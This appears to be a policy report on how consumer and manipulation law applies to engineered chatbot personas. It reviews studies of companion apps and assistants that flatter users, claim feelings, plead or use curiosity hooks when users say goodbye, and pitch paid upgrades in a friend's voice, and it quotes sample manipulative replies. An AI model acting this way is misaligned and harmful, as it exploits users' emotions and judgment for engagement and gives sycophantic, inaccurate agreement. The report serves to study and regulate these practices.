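# Regulating engineered chatbot personas under consumer protection and manipulation law

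## What is an engineered chatbot persona, and why does consumer law reach it?

An engineered persona is the stable personality that a company gives a chatbot through training, instructions, memory, voice and product design. It includes the chatbot's tone, how readily it agrees with the user, whether it claims to have feelings, and what it writes when they want to leave. General assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT have one, and so do companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship.

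Several bodies of law bear on these choices. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (UCPD) sets a general ban on unfair dealing with consumers, and the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (DFA) to replace the UCPD. The UK has its own unfair-practices rules. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices, and several states have passed laws aimed at companion chatbots. China has also drawn up its own rules.

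General consumer laws are relevant to a chatbot's personality, though they contain no rules about it, because a company sells the chatbot and its personality may affect what customers decide to buy, keep or cancel. How far the company is answerable depends partly on how much of the persona it chooses.

### How a company makes a persona

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the model learns to simulate many characters during this training, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant.

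Preference training does much of the refining. People compare two replies to the same conversation and pick the better one, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their picks. In the usual form, the reward model gives reply *a* in conversation *x* a score *r(x, a)*, and the chance that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}$$

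Two replies with equal scores are predicted to have even odds of being chosen, and a wider gap means a more confident prediction. The company then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The formula does not measure truth or the user's good, so the chatbot will flatter users if the people choosing between replies like flattery.

A company can also train a model to adopt a character described in writing. The large laboratories keep most of their training methods private, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a complete one in *Open Character Training*. They wrote about ten first-person statements ("I am...") for each character. A larger model, told to embody the statements, wrote the preferred replies, and the smaller model being trained wrote the rejected ones without the statements. After learning from these pairs, the smaller model wrote thousands of reflections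 on its own character and conversations with itself, and was then trained on those too. The eleven resulting personas included a "sycophantic" one that always agrees and a "loving" one that validates feelings. When asked where to buy steroids, the sample personas all declined, each in its own manner. The trained characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by instructions alone, and scores on common ability tests hardly changed. The models were small, but the result suggests that a company can increase or reduce warmth or flattery without making the product less capable.

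Writing instructions is a cheaper way to create a persona. The company puts them in a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation, usually where the user can't see it. According to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*, in 2025 the website of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, exposed the prompts behind several personas. One was Ani, a romantic anime companion, whom xAI's instructions describe as "codependent", according to MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*. Such an instruction gives a regulator very direct evidence that the company designed the trait.

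Memory lets the chatbot refer to a shared past. A voice and an avatar can make it seem embodied. Euronews (2025) reported that Ani has an "affection system" in which the user's conversational choices affect whether she blushes or sends a heart. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI's 2024 voice mode sighed and paused for breath, and that outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their testing ended.

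The last step is testing on the public. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took a social chat model through fifteen versions for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, split into breadth (how regularly people used the characters during the test week) and depth (how much people used them, among those who used them at all). Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. Other models learned from real users' behaviour to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and Meta used these predictions to help select training examples. It then typically gave each new version to a random tenth of traffic for a week and compared it with the current one. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch raised engagement, the best by 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.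 Meta also screened out unsafe replies and made safety a condition of release, but it optimised for engagement. An earlier paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), describes a thirty-day trial in which rewarding replies that kept a conversation going improved retention.

Companies do not choose every human-like trait their chatbots show. In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic writes that it trains its chatbot Claude to respond warmly, but that human-like behaviour seems to be the default and that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. *The Assistant Axis*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests that training ties a model only loosely to its intended persona. A company can therefore truthfully say that it did not write every line its chatbot produces, but it would have more trouble denying that it chose a trait it had measured in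 a live test and then released.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a training signal changing a personality began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive, but the update made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

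OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the error to too much weight on short-term feedback.

How the update passed review matters more for the law. Small-scale tests showed that users liked the new version, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were also more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. Nobody seems to have set out to make the chatbot flattering, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the user data, despite the team's warning. It later called that decision wrong.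 OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full rollback the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the earlier version was also too flattering.

Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we cannot tell from the episode how much the thumbs signal did by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that comes closer to isolating the effect of such a signal. It compared three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight their training put on winning a heart-shaped "Love" reaction. The heaviest weighting raised Love reactions by 28%, from a base of about one message in a thousand. The tone became more positive and "bubbly", and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by 16%. The model also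 said goodbye too often, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a chat. The effect of rewarding affection therefore depends on which user behaviour the company counts, and it does not automatically produce a chatbot that tries to prolong conversations.

### What companies and users get out of it

A subscription business needs customers to stay. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, compares chatbots with social networks. Leaving Facebook means losing touch with friends who are still there. Changing chatbots is much easier, so emotional attachment can be what keeps people from leaving. That account fits what happened in August 2025, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and users' protests made the company restore it within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff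 that the safer replacement was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Intimacy also yields data, because people disclose more to a chatbot that seems empathetic. Goutbeek argues that advertising makes those disclosures more valuable. In 2024 Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI announced advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) dates the start of the US trial to 9 February. The advertisements were due to reach 31 European markets on 24 August, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October they were available in 89 countries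 and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

OpenAI chooses advertisements in ChatGPT based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to advertisements. It labels them and separates them from answers. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence answers and that it does not optimise for time spent. Goutbeek expects such promises to erode, as Facebook's did. This forecast is based on incentives and is not evidence that advertising has already changed ChatGPT's personality.

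Users also benefit from chatbot personas. Companion chatbots can reduce reported loneliness, and Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that a chatbot with no human qualities would hardly be a companion. OpenAI now lets customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". A rule that banned all warmth would take away something many people want. But test users also preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o, so preference in a short trial is weak evidence that a persona is good for users.

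### A hypothetical assistant

Suppose that a company sells a general-purpose assistant to consumers in the EU, the UK and the United States for a monthly fee. Using the methods above, it has tuned four behaviours:

1. The assistant is warm and agrees with the user by default.
2. It says that it has feelings and misses the user.
3. It pleads when the user says goodbye.
4. It recommends a paid upgrade, or a sponsor's product, in the voice of a friend.

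The fourth goes beyond anything OpenAI describes for ChatGPT. The example leaves open whether the recommendation is labeled, because rules on hidden advertising may depend on that.

### The basic legal ideas

EU law has the most developed vocabulary, and UK law uses much of it. A trader is anyone acting for business purposes, which here means the company. It cannot pass responsibility to a character it built. A commercial practice is anything a trader does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. The UCPD applies before, during and after a sale, so conduct during a subscription can count as a commercial practice. The upgrade pitch in behaviour 4 plainly counts. Behaviour 1 is harder to classify, because the company can argue that an agreeable manner is the product itself and that the customer got what they paid for.

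Under the UCPD's general test, a practice is unfair only if it also distorts, or is likely to distort, a transactional decision, meaning a decision about whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or use a product, or to exercise a right over it. Courts interpret this broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that even the decision to enter a shop counts. The Commission's 2021 guidance extends the idea to continuing to use an online service, for instance by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, a chatbot's plea that keeps someone chatting for another half hour could matter even if they spend no money at the time.

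Consumer law usually judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If the practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, the law considers the average member of that group instead. Loneliness is not one of the listed causes of vulnerability. Teo and colleagues add that some vulnerabilities emerge only through the relationship with the chatbot, so a customer may be an average consumer on the day of purchase but vulnerable six months later.

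### Persuasion and manipulation

Consumer law lets traders persuade, and a salesman breaks no rule by being warm. It is harder to say when influence becomes manipulation, which works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, surveys definitions from medicine, politics and law and finds that they all involve deception or trickery. Two philosophical accounts are more exact, but they classify behaviour 3 differently.

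Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how someone decides. Persuasion is open, and its target can weigh it. For Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the wrong lies in trying to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that ought to govern them. A manipulator can do this openly, for example by making someone feel guilt that the situation does not warrant.

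A chatbot that begs a user to stay does so openly. On Noggle's account, the plea can still be manipulative because it invites the user to feel guilty about abandoning something that, as far as the company knows, suffers no loss when the window closes. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the plea is manipulative only if some part of it is hidden. The hidden part would most likely be the company's reason for the plea, if tests had shown that it keeps people online.

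The disagreement affects whether disclosure can solve the problem. If the wrong is secrecy, the right disclosure could cure it, though "this is an AI" may not be enough because it doesn't explain why the plea is there. If the wrong is provoking unwarranted guilt, users can read every label and still feel guilty. Krook similarly argues that personified chatbots can harm even users who know they are talking to a machine.

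## What manipulative behaviour has been found in chatbot personas?

Of the hypothetical assistant's four behaviours, the best evidence is for the third, pleading when the user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) documents how popular companion apps respond to a goodbye, then tests the same kinds of response on people.

In three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in very long ones. Users who say goodbye tend to be more engaged, and they give the app a clear signal that they are about to leave.

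### How companion apps answer a goodbye

The audit covered 200 farewells on each of PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. No human users took part, although the paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells". OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the app's next reply. Two of the researchers read the replies, worked out six categories of emotional manipulation and sorted the replies into them.

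PolyBuzz used at least one of the tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used any. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that nobody on the team had expected the number to be so high.

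The table lists the six tactics. Its last two columns come from the experiment described below. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye | Average seconds spent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
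| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3.2% | not tested | not tested |
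| Neutral farewell, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |

The two coders agreed almost every time, which shows that the categories were clear enough to apply consistently but doesn't settle whether everything in them is manipulation. For example, a polite host might also say "You're leaving already?" Emotional neglect and restraint are harder to excuse, and together they account for at most 129 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used any tactic.

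It is also unclear who wrote the personas the researchers tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they chatted with randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.AI advertises that its users create characters. Some of the possessiveness may therefore come from another user's writing, although the company still chose to host and display it.

### Where "up to 14 times" comes from

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers built on GPT-4. The software then told participants to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

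The abstract's claim that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×" is based on the average number of messages people sent after the goodbye. Those who got the neutral farewell sent 0.23, so at least three quarters of them sent none. Those who got the fear-of-missing-out reply sent 3.60. That is nearly 16 times as many, but the *increase* is between 14 and 15 times the baseline, which is probably where the 14 comes from. The fear-of-missing-out reply produced between three and four extra messages on average. It kept people for 98 seconds instead of 16, a sixfold difference, so the effect looks much smaller in time than in messages. The needy reply added less than one message and about 26 seconds.

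These are still large effects for a sentence or two of text, and all five replies led to more messages, more words and more time in the chat than the neutral one. But the neutral farewell closes the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" practically asks for an answer. An innocent question might also have kept people for another minute, but the experiment did not include one. The researchers also paid participants and told them when to say goodbye, so the replies did not have to overcome a real wish to leave.

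The abstract mentions four preregistered experiments, but the body describes only three with participants. The second experiment, with 1,160 people, varied how long they chatted before saying goodbye. The fear-of-missing-out reply worked about equally well after five minutes and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need much of a relationship. People who received it rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with 50 to 52 for those who received the neutral farewell. Enjoyment was between 56 and 58 in every group.

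### Curiosity, anger and backlash

The researchers also estimated how much each of four feelings that participants reported contributed to the effect. Curiosity helped explain why the fear-of-missing-out reply worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent short retorts. Enjoyment explained none of the effect.

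The experiment also gave no sign that pleas succeed by provoking the unwarranted guilt that Noggle had in mind. But the researchers had doubted that anyone would feel much guilt towards a chatbot they had known for fifteen minutes. People who have talked to the same companion for a year may react differently.

Much of the continued engagement came from people trying to leave without being rude. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that 75% of participants had repeated that they were leaving and 43% had replied politely. One responded to Jessie's pleas by reassuring her and telling her to take care of herself.

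The last experiment measured the risk to the company. Its 1,137 participants read a single exchange from a fictional app and gave ratings out of 100. Their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the needy reply and 74 after the reply in which the chatbot described grabbing the user's arm. Agreement that the company deserved to be sued averaged 17, 31 and 37 respectively. Participants in the first experiment had also complained unprompted on Reddit that their chatbot was "clingy" and "possessive", and some compared it to abusive former partners.

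The fear-of-missing-out reply produced no measurable backlash, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. The most effective tactic was therefore also among the least likely to cause complaints. A regulator who relies on complaints will hear about clumsy pleas to stay but miss the fear-of-missing-out messages, while a company that tests farewells for both retention and customer satisfaction will tend to end up using them. According to a newer summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a chat when they perceive a manipulative intent, which is an argument for telling users why a message appears.

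### Counting dark patterns

The farewell study covers one moment in a conversation, while two 2026 reports cover the whole product. Both reports give large numbers, but they count different things.

In May 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organisation in Washington, published *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, which lists 37 dark patterns in five groups: data collection, misleading information, lost autonomy, false emotional connection and coercive selling. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) selected patterns that could apply to chatbots from the published literature on websites, games and other interfaces, then worked out what each would look like in a chatbot. Their examples come from news reports, earlier research and their own trial prompts, and they warn that a chatbot may answer differently next time.

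All four behaviours of the hypothetical assistant appear on the list. Sycophancy is listed by name, "playacting" covers a chatbot that describes a film it "watched" or its disappointment that the user is leaving, and "agents playing on emotion" covers the plea. As an example of the sales pitch in a friend's voice, Joshi and colleagues cite a 2024 complaint alleging that Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" and, when the user could not open them, replied that maybe someday they would "upgrade to the pro version together". The examples also include general assistants. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers offering to reveal something if the user wants it, much like the most effective farewell hook.

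The 37 types are possible designs, and some may not exist yet. Joshi and colleagues write that they have no evidence of companies targeting users at vulnerable moments, and that nobody has yet observed a chatbot demanding payment to avoid losing something, such as its memories of the user. They also say that their use of "dark pattern" is broader than the legal one. For example, they count ChatGPT and Claude asking for room dimensions as drawing out personal data, even though the user wanted advice on furniture and it would be hard to give good advice without them.

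*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), a study from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, chosen as the most-used companion apps focused on relationships and customisable characters. In November 2025 one researcher followed a script on each app, creating a character, trying the free features, buying a subscription, cancelling it, and returning after 4 and 25 hours away. Others watched the recordings and noted every instance of a pattern on a shared template. In the later rounds two people annotated each app separately, then met to match their notes and record disagreements.

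The study found 276 dark patterns. Eighty-seven involved missing, unclear or false information, 100 involved how the app presented choices, and 89 fitted neither group. Many have little to do with personality. For example, a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" would be a dark pattern in any app. The 171 instances of anthropomorphism, where the app presented the character as human-like, are more relevant to personas. The most common kind, with 61 instances, suggested that the character had inner states such as emotions or hunger. The second most common was claims that it could act in the physical world, for instance by going out for coffee.

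Some of the findings connect the persona directly to money. Replika places the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar reacts happily to purchases. Paradot told the user that the character was forming memories, then asked for payment when the user tried to see them. When the researchers said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. HiWaifu's reply also had a hint of guilt, but it ended with the character walking away.

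The totals are less informative than these details. An app with more screens gives annotators more to find, so Replika's 51 instances of anthropomorphism against Linky's 18 don't show that Replika is almost three times as human-like. The totals also don't reflect severity, since a false statement about a subscription counts the same as a notification setting that is on by default. Annotators disagreed on about 6% of the dark patterns in the two main groups and 12% of the rest, where one dispute was whether a character's thanks after a purchase should count. Rauh and colleagues observed only new accounts and didn't measure how users responded. Their audit is good evidence that these features exist in popular apps, but it can't show how often an ordinary user encounters them or whether they change what anyone buys.

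### Automated tests, and who decides what is manipulative

Hand coding is slow, and an audit goes out of date when a company changes its model, but an automated benchmark can be rerun on each new version. The best known for this purpose is *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which has 660 prompts in six categories, including sycophancy, anthropomorphism and "user retention" (trying to create a sense of friendship). Other language models grade the replies. Across models from five companies, these graders flagged a dark pattern in an average of 48% of cases.

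That average combines very different categories, including harmful content and favouring the developer's own products. The models tested are also old, so the percentage isn't a reliable description of today's chatbots. More fundamentally, the test grades a model's answer to a prompt without the system prompt, memory, avatar and buttons that make up much of a commercial persona. Rauh and colleagues found 67 of their 171 instances of anthropomorphism in the interface, which this kind of test doesn't cover.

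Tests that use a single prompt also miss behaviour that takes time to develop. In *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had one model play the user in a longer conversation, and many human-like behaviours appeared only after several turns. The farewell audit used a similar method on finished apps, so it is more relevant to a regulator than a test of the underlying model, but four exchanges is still a very short conversation.

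In most automated tests, researchers define which replies count as manipulative and a language model applies the definitions. For *AI Watchdog* (2026), a tool meant to detect dark patterns during a conversation, GPT-4o powered the test scenario and Meta's Llama 3.3 classified the messages. A model can apply a definition thousands of times, but it may miss problems that it shares with the model it is grading. If companies have trained both to sound warm, for example, the grader may not flag excessive warmth. Checking a sample of its classifications against human judgments helps, provided that the humans agree with each other. The Trinity annotators found it hardest to agree on the newer patterns.

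Users could also judge what counts as manipulative, but their answers depend on the question. Participants in the farewell research rated the fear-of-missing-out reply as manipulative but were no more inclined to sue over it. Regulators need a still narrower test, as suggested by the title of *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), a study of regulatory practitioners' views on automated detection. A high benchmark score could reasonably prompt an investigation, but it would not establish a breach, because the people who wrote the categories were not applying any particular statute.

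### Did the company design it?

Rauh and colleagues use a definition of "dark pattern" that does not depend on the designer's intent. That makes sense for an audit, since outsiders can see what an app does but not why. Investigators may still want to establish intent, because it can matter under some laws and affects how much blame a company deserves. Joshi and colleagues note that dark patterns in ordinary interfaces usually result from explicit design choices, whereas a chatbot can produce one that nobody planned.

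Flourish never used a manipulative farewell, while PolyBuzz used one in most of its replies, so companion chatbots evidently don't have to plead with users to stay. De Freitas and colleagues see this as support for the idea that design intent shapes behaviour. I would give it less weight because Flourish is a single app that differs from the others in its purpose, business model and perhaps underlying model. The researchers also leave open whether the pleas come from prompts, optimisation or side effects of training, and whether designers know how common they are.

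Interface features are easier to attribute to a company's decisions than a chatbot's statements are. A model may say that it is sad as a result of its training, but somebody at the company decided to put an avatar behind a payment screen or to reward users for logging in every day.

The most direct evidence about what the chatbot writes is a system prompt like the one for xAI's Ani. A prompt that doesn't mention goodbyes is much weaker evidence, because how the chatbot responds to them may come from training.

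An investigator would therefore look next at what the company rewarded. As described above, Meta trained models to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes. If a company scored farewell replies this way, then on De Freitas and colleagues' numbers, "before you go, I want to say one more thing" would easily outscore a polite goodbye, and the chatbot could learn to use such hooks without anyone writing one. The investigator would want to know whether the company had noticed this and excluded goodbyes from the reward. But the reward alone isn't enough to predict how often a chatbot will use manipulative farewells. Chai's researchers ran the 2023 trial that rewarded replies for keeping conversations going, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them.

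Product experiments can show what the company knew, for instance that one way of answering a goodbye kept people online after they said they wanted to leave. Records of staff objections, such as the warning OpenAI's team gave before the GPT-4o update, can also show this.

In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which had allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said that it had removed those passages. The standards permitted such conversations but did not instruct the chatbots to flirt, so they are weaker evidence of design than Ani's prompt. But they rule out the defence that nobody at Meta had considered that such conversations might happen. Reuters also reported that a Meta chatbot had repeatedly assured a 76-year-old man that it was a real woman and given him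 an address to visit. Joshi and colleagues cite this case as an example of misrepresentation.

Many companies may have no document this explicit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) raises the possibility that human-like cues have become so normal in the industry that designers don't see them as an ethical problem. In that case, designers would discuss retention and warmth in their messages but not manipulation, even if they had chosen the behaviour deliberately.

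## Do people become attached to tuned personas, and are they harmed?

The farewell experiments measured a few extra minutes of chat. To learn how a tuned persona affects people over weeks or months, researchers have to measure attachment, emotional dependence and harm, which public debate often treats as the same thing.

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. Researchers measure it by asking users how sad they feel when a conversation ends, or how well they feel the chatbot understands them. Emotional dependence means relying on the chatbot for emotional needs so heavily that the reliance harms the user or makes leaving hard. Researchers measure it with questionnaires about distress when separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Harm means some part of the user's life gets worse. Researchers look for it with scales of loneliness, depression and anxiety, and by asking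 how much time users spend with other people.

People can be fond of a chatbot without being harmed, but measures of attachment and dependence overlap. Sadness at separation counts as attachment in one of the main trials and as dependence in another, so a headline about "dependence" may describe fairly ordinary fondness.

### Turning a persona's warmth up and down

The most direct test of persona tuning comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was.

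To set the warmth, the researchers changed the model's internal numbers instead of its instructions. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. They then added a multiple of it while the model was writing:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. Relationship-seeking covered humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of investment in the user. It therefore combined the hypothetical assistant's warmth with its claimed feelings, and the trial can't separate their effects.

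The table compares everyone who had a warm version with everyone who had a cold one. Most outcomes are on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people typically differ.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
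| Relying on it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (no clear difference) |

Warmth made people more attached but neither improved nor damaged their average well-being over a month. The estimate for emotional health has a margin of about 0.05 SD either way, so any average effect is likely very small. But the comparison is with a deliberately cold chatbot, so some of the difference in attachment may reflect coldness putting people off.

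The appeal of warmth also faded. Warm versions began 11 points ahead on engagement but were only 4 ahead by the twentieth session, while sadness at the end of conversations kept growing. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between wanting and liking, a pattern familiar from addiction research. They acknowledge that novelty also fades in healthy friendships while the bond deepens, but they are more worried here because people felt less understood as the weeks went by.

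The researchers sorted participants by these trends and put 23% in a "dependency" profile, in which sadness at separation rose while liking fell. Warm versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or roughly four percentage points. Among people who had a warm version and also discussed emotional topics, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who did neither. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the profile is not a clinical diagnosis and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access.

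The study also tested behaviour by letting people spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Warm and cold versions did not differ on average, partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye.

Attachment and appeal both peaked at a warmth setting of about *λ* = 0.5, and the warmest setting put people off. A company that adjusts warmth until users like it best would therefore tend to end up near the setting that produces the most attachment, even if it never aimed for attachment. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models, and the typical 2025 release scored about 0.28.

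### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most frequently cited trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice. They also assigned a type of conversation, which was personal (for example, what the person was most grateful for), impersonal or anything the person liked. System prompts made the engaging voice more expressive and responsive, so comparing the two voices is a small test of persona.

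Allowing for time spent, people using either the engaging or the neutral voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. The differences were tiny; on a scale from 1 to 5, people using the engaging voice were about 0.1 points less dependent. These advantages faded with longer daily use, and the neutral voice, not the engaging one, was then associated with less socialising and more compulsive use. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

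People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. If a persona harms people by keeping them talking, an analysis that holds time spent constant leaves out part of that harm.

News reports focused on a different finding, that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This was a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. People having a bad month may have talked more. Adjusting for initial loneliness reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

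On average, participants became a little less lonely and socialised a little less. Since everyone had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues can't rule out that holidays or the season caused both changes. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

Usage was also low. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day on it, far more than participants spent in any trial described here.

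### Trials of agreement and memory in 2026

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) isolated one trait, agreement, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their longest experiment, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone but differed in how they responded to the user's views.

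People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They spent as much time with others as before, and their mood was no different. The researchers' explanation is that effortless understanding from a chatbot makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. The effect is small, and the study used dilemmas where flattery could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship. Still, the randomised design provides evidence that agreeableness alone can slightly reduce people's satisfaction with their social life outside the chat. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

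A chatbot's memory seems to have little effect on how attached people become to it. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier sessions, some had a profile of the user from a questionnaire, and some had neither. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups. Kirk and colleagues also found that memory had little effect. Memory may be more useful to advertisers, because people's personal disclosures increased faster when the chatbot remembered them.

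After the five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice. The group with questionnaire profiles showed no drop. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a profile feels more like a machine and so replaces friends less easily. That is a guess, and because the study had no group without a chatbot, it is hard to tell whether the chatbots caused the drop.

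### Evidence that companions help

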